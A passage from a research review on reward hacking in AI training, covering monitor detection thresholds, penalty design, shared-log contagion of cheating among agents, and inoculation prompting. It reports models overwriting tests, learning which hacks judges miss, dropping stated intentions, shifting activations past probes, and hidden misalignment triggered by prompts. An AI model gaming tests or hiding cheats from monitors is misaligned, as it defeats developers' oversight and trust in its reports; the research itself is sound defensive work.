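If the agent can solve 30% of its tasks honestly, the monitor must catch more than 35% of hacks. If it can solve only 5%, the monitor must catch more than 47.5%. The monitor must catch a larger share of hacks on harder tasks because honest work on them brings less reward.

A larger penalty lowers the requirement. If a detected hack costs c instead of 1, the threshold becomes (1 − p) / (1 + c):

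| Cost of a detected hack | Agent solves 30% honestly | Agent solves 5% honestly |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (it only loses the reward) | 70% | 95% |
| 1 | 35% | 47.5% |
| 3 | 17.5% | 23.8% |

A very large penalty can discourage honest work too, because the monitor sometimes flags it by mistake. Suppose the penalty is 1 and the monitor flags 5% of honest attempts, each of which then scores −1 whether or not it succeeded. The detection thresholds rise to about 38% for the easier tasks and 50% for the harder ones. At that false positive rate, the monitor in *Terminal Wrench* caught 44% of hacks when it could read only the agent's actions, which would be enough for only the easier tasks. With a penalty of 3, an honest attempt at the harder tasks scores 0.95 × 0.05 − 0.05 × 3 ≈ −0.10 on average, so an agent that could avoid the monitor by doing nothing would do better not to try.

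In real training runs, the penalty for cheating can be too small to discourage it. In one set of runs described in *HackTrace*, a cheating solution still earned a reward of 0.56 after the penalty, while a failed attempt earned about −0.08. Cheating was therefore still the best option on problems with tests that no honest solution could pass.

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) tested penalties on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, in a coding task where it could overwrite the tests. Adding easier problems to the training mix reduced hacking, as the calculation predicts. They also simulated a monitor that was right 90% of the time and erred at random. They estimate that, under this monitor, hacking earned an average reward of 0.8 and an honest attempt about 1.25. The model mostly learned to solve the problems.

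### When penalties lead to concealment

Real monitors did much worse than the simulated ones. Wong and colleagues repeated each experiment ten times with different training orders. When they used an AI judge or a probe (a small classifier that reads the model's activations) to apply the penalties, most runs still ended in hacking. Simulated monitors with random errors did as well or better, even when less accurate at the start. A model can learn which kinds of hack a judge tends to miss, but random errors have no pattern for it to exploit. For example, hacks with an explanation after the code made up 5% of all hacks when there was no monitor and 29% under the judge.

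The calculation above treats d as fixed, but training can lower it. Baum concludes that more training can make an agent less safe by making it better at evading the monitor, and that improving the monitor leads to repeated rounds of new evasion and further improvements. Baker and colleagues had seen an early form of this evasion when their penalised model kept hacking but stopped writing down its intention.

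*Fixed or just hidden?* (2026) works out when a penalty makes hidden cheating more profitable than open cheating. Let q be the chance that a detected cheat loses its reward of 1, and let h be the cost of hiding it, such as the extra work involved. Hiding pays when

q × (d_open − d_hidden) > h,

where d_open and d_hidden are the chances that the monitor detects each kind.

Suppose the monitor detects 90% of open cheats and 30% of hidden ones. A cheat earns the agent 1 unless developers detect it and act, and hiding it always subtracts 0.2. If developers act on only a fifth of detections, open cheating earns an average of 1 − 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.82 and hidden cheating earns 1 − 0.2 × 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.74, so the agent does better to cheat openly. If they act on every detection, open cheating earns only 0.10 and hidden cheating earns 1 − 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.50. Strict enforcement makes cheating less profitable,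 but if the agent responds by hiding its cheats, the detection rate falls from 90% to 30%.

The same analysis covers two alternatives. One is to ensure that undetected cheating earns nothing, which in practice means repairing the test. The other is to reward an agent for correctly reporting that a task is impossible. In the example, that reward would have to be slightly more than 0.50. An agent might then falsely report that a solvable task was impossible, if the effort of solving it reduced the agent's net reward by more than 0.50 (for instance, because training penalised long runs). Developers would then have to check the reports. Zhong and colleagues' results suggest that letting an agent report a problem can help even without a reward, since GPT-5 cheated far less when it could end a task by asking for human help.

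How developers apply the penalty also seems to matter. *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026) reports that lowering the reward for detected hacks kept hacking low in all three training runs. Adding the monitor's verdict directly to the loss, the quantity that training minimises, was less reliable. Afterwards, the monitors no longer raised an alarm even when the researchers gave the models the text of known hacks. But Wong and colleagues found that ordinary reward penalties could also shift a model's activations away from what a probe detects. With a probe trained on data from other settings, this happened only after hacking had become common. A probe trained on examples of the same hack suppressed the hacking, but the model's activations still shifted in runs with a new training order.

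Models can cheat less without concealing more. *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares 44 model versions on tasks where passing every test requires breaking the written rules, so any version that passes them all has cheated. Versions that cheated less were more likely to tell the user that a test contradicted the instructions, and Claude Opus 5 did so in every report. The tasks do not show which training methods produced the improvement.

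### Rejected work can still spread the hack

Rejecting a hacked solution stops it from being used, but other agents may still read it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments on what those agents do next. The experiments included 20,111 agents, counting each model session in each round as one agent, and most used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. The tasks came from *ImpossibleBench*, and each had one faulty test. The instructions prohibited special-casing the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task.

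Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a file showing each member's previous submission and whether the system had accepted it. In the first round, when the file was still empty, 33% cheated. The cause was apparently a sentence in the team instructions saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Of 68 agents working alone with that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents without it.

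After the first round, 94% of agents that saw an accepted cheat in the file also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In later experiments, Vaid planted cheats in the file to control what agents saw. One accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna and from 9% to 86% for the older GPT-4.1.

Changing only the label on a cheat greatly changed how often agents copied it, but most still copied a cheat marked as rejected in the file. With a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance, 68% copied it. Vaid also replaced the automatic check with an AI reviewer, which approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Even so, 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat (34%) cheated.

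Agents may have copied accepted cheats because they took acceptance as permission. They often cited it in their reasoning, and the experiments with labels support this explanation. But permission cannot explain why agents also copied rejected cheats. The file also contained a way to pass a test that every correct solution failed, and a rejection label does not remove that information.

Cheating carried over to new work within the same conversation. When the second problem came with an empty file, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat on their first problem cheated, compared with 32% of those whose first file had also been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. Starting a new conversation therefore removed most of the effect.

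Some models copied cheats more readily than others. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied one, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a cheat that had been accepted. This may not hold for all Claude models or all settings. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) studied teams in which a planning agent directs a coding agent. Coding agents almost never hacked under an honest planner, but hacked up to 41% of the time under a planner that hacked. Vaid notes that Claude Opus 4.7 copied hacks from teammates' code far more often than GPT-5.5 did in this study.

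### What agents should see in a shared log

Developers keep logs so that people and monitors can find out what went wrong, and agents often read the same logs to build on earlier work. Vaid's results are a reason to separate these uses. Developers could give auditors the full record, including rejected hacks, and show other agents only work that passed tests hidden from the agent that wrote it. For rejected work, the log shown to agents could include a note that the test was faulty, but not the code that got past it.

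Vaid recommends the hidden tests but has not tested whether removing rejected cheats stops the spread. Removing them would not stop all cheating, since agents in the first round cheated with nothing to copy. Agents can also cheat more after seeing honest work fail. When the file showed six honest teammates who had all failed the test, 14% of agents cheated, compared with none when it was empty.

Warnings helped most when they came early. In one experiment, the file contained an unlabeled cheat, and a warning in the team's chat cut the number of cheating agents from 54 of 84 to 18. In a related experiment, a second warning removed nearly all the remaining cheating. But once the system had accepted the cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning. A note in the file, above an honest agent's code, barely helped.

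Cheating also spread through larger groups. In networks of 256 agents, each agent saw the code of six neighbours, and one planted agent always cheated. On one problem, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. All the experiments used programming problems that no honest agent could pass. Agents may be less likely to copy a rejected hack when the file also contains an honest solution that works.

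### Permitting the hack during training

Training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as cheating on tests, may produce other, often worse, kinds. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported finding it in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) recount in *Conditional misalignment* that ordinary safety training afterwards removed the misbehaviour from chat-like tests, but that up to 70% remained when the model worked as an agent.

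A different remedy, inoculation prompting, worked better. Developers tell the model during training that the unwanted behaviour is acceptable, then leave out this instruction when people use the model. The model may still learn to hack, but it no longer has to learn that it is a system that breaks rules. MacDiarmid and colleagues reported that this reduced the wider misbehaviour by 75% to 90%, and that Anthropic had begun using the method to train Claude. They suggest that a model learns from its pretraining text to associate cheating with other wrongdoing, and that the instruction breaks this association.

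The method is meant to limit the damage from hacks that developers fail to prevent. It does not repair the faulty test, and the model may keep using the hack.

Dubiński and colleagues found that the wider misbehaviour can persist in hidden form, with a model behaving well in standard tests but badly when a prompt resembles its training. They call this conditional misalignment. In one experiment, they trained GPT-4.1 to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, with an instruction that made this acceptable. When they later used the same instruction with unrelated questions, the model's answers were harmful or otherwise misaligned 21.6% of the time if another model had written its training examples, and 11.6% if it had written them itself.

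A different instruction from the original can also be the trigger. In another experiment, researchers trained GPT-4.1 on data that would normally have taught it to identify as Hitler when a question had a certain format, but they added the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" during training. The trained model rarely claimed to be Hitler without that instruction but did so almost every time with it. The instruction "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also brought the persona back in many cases.

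More familiar fixes had the same weakness. After training on a mix of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful answers, GPT-4o seemed well behaved in standard tests. But 22.3% of its answers were misaligned when the prompt asked for them as text inside a Python program.

These findings don't contradict Anthropic's result. MacDiarmid and colleagues used RL, in which the model learns from its own attempts, and their model reasoned in writing throughout. Dubiński and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning on small datasets and found that both features helped. For DeepSeek-V3.1, training on answers together with their reasoning lowered misalignment under the original instruction from 18.4% to 3.1%. Reward hacking may also be easier to inoculate against than a dictator persona, because a model associates reward hacking less strongly with evil.

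But the 75% to 90% reduction was measured without the inoculation prompt. Real users sometimes write similar things, for instance that they only need the tests to pass and don't mind how. Developers need to test directly whether such requests bring back the wider misbehaviour in a model like Claude.

Developers may be able to choose tests for suppressed behaviour more systematically. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that a prompt is more likely to bring back suppressed behaviour if it puts the model into an internal state close to the one the inoculation prompt produced. Similarity between these states predicted a trigger's strength better than similarity in wording. Inventing a special word for the instruction does not avoid the problem. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), every prompt that contained a cue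 raised misalignment, and prompts that negated the instruction or used ordinary synonyms often did too.

Baum raises a related concern about training a model separately to be safe and to complete tasks. If the model can tell which kind of training it is in, it can learn to respect safety rules in one and ignore them in the other.

### Removing what the model learned

Anthropic's 2026 research on a reward-seeking model suggests why developers would want an alternative to penalties. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward et al., 2026) cites that research for the risk that reward hacking could generalise to autonomous cyberattacks. It also cites the research as an example of how models trained against AI judges can learn to get around them through actions as well as persuasive answers.

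A method called GRAFT lets the model learn from a detected hack but confines the changes to a separate set of parameters, which the developers delete after training. Because a hack keeps its reward when a monitor catches it, the model doesn't have the incentive to disguise hacks that a penalty would create.

In experiments by Hu and colleagues, deleting the parameters also prevented hacks that the monitors could not detect, and the model still learned the intended task. This would be a considerable advantage over blocking and penalties, which depend on developers recognising each hack. So far they have tested the method only on small models with simple monitors.
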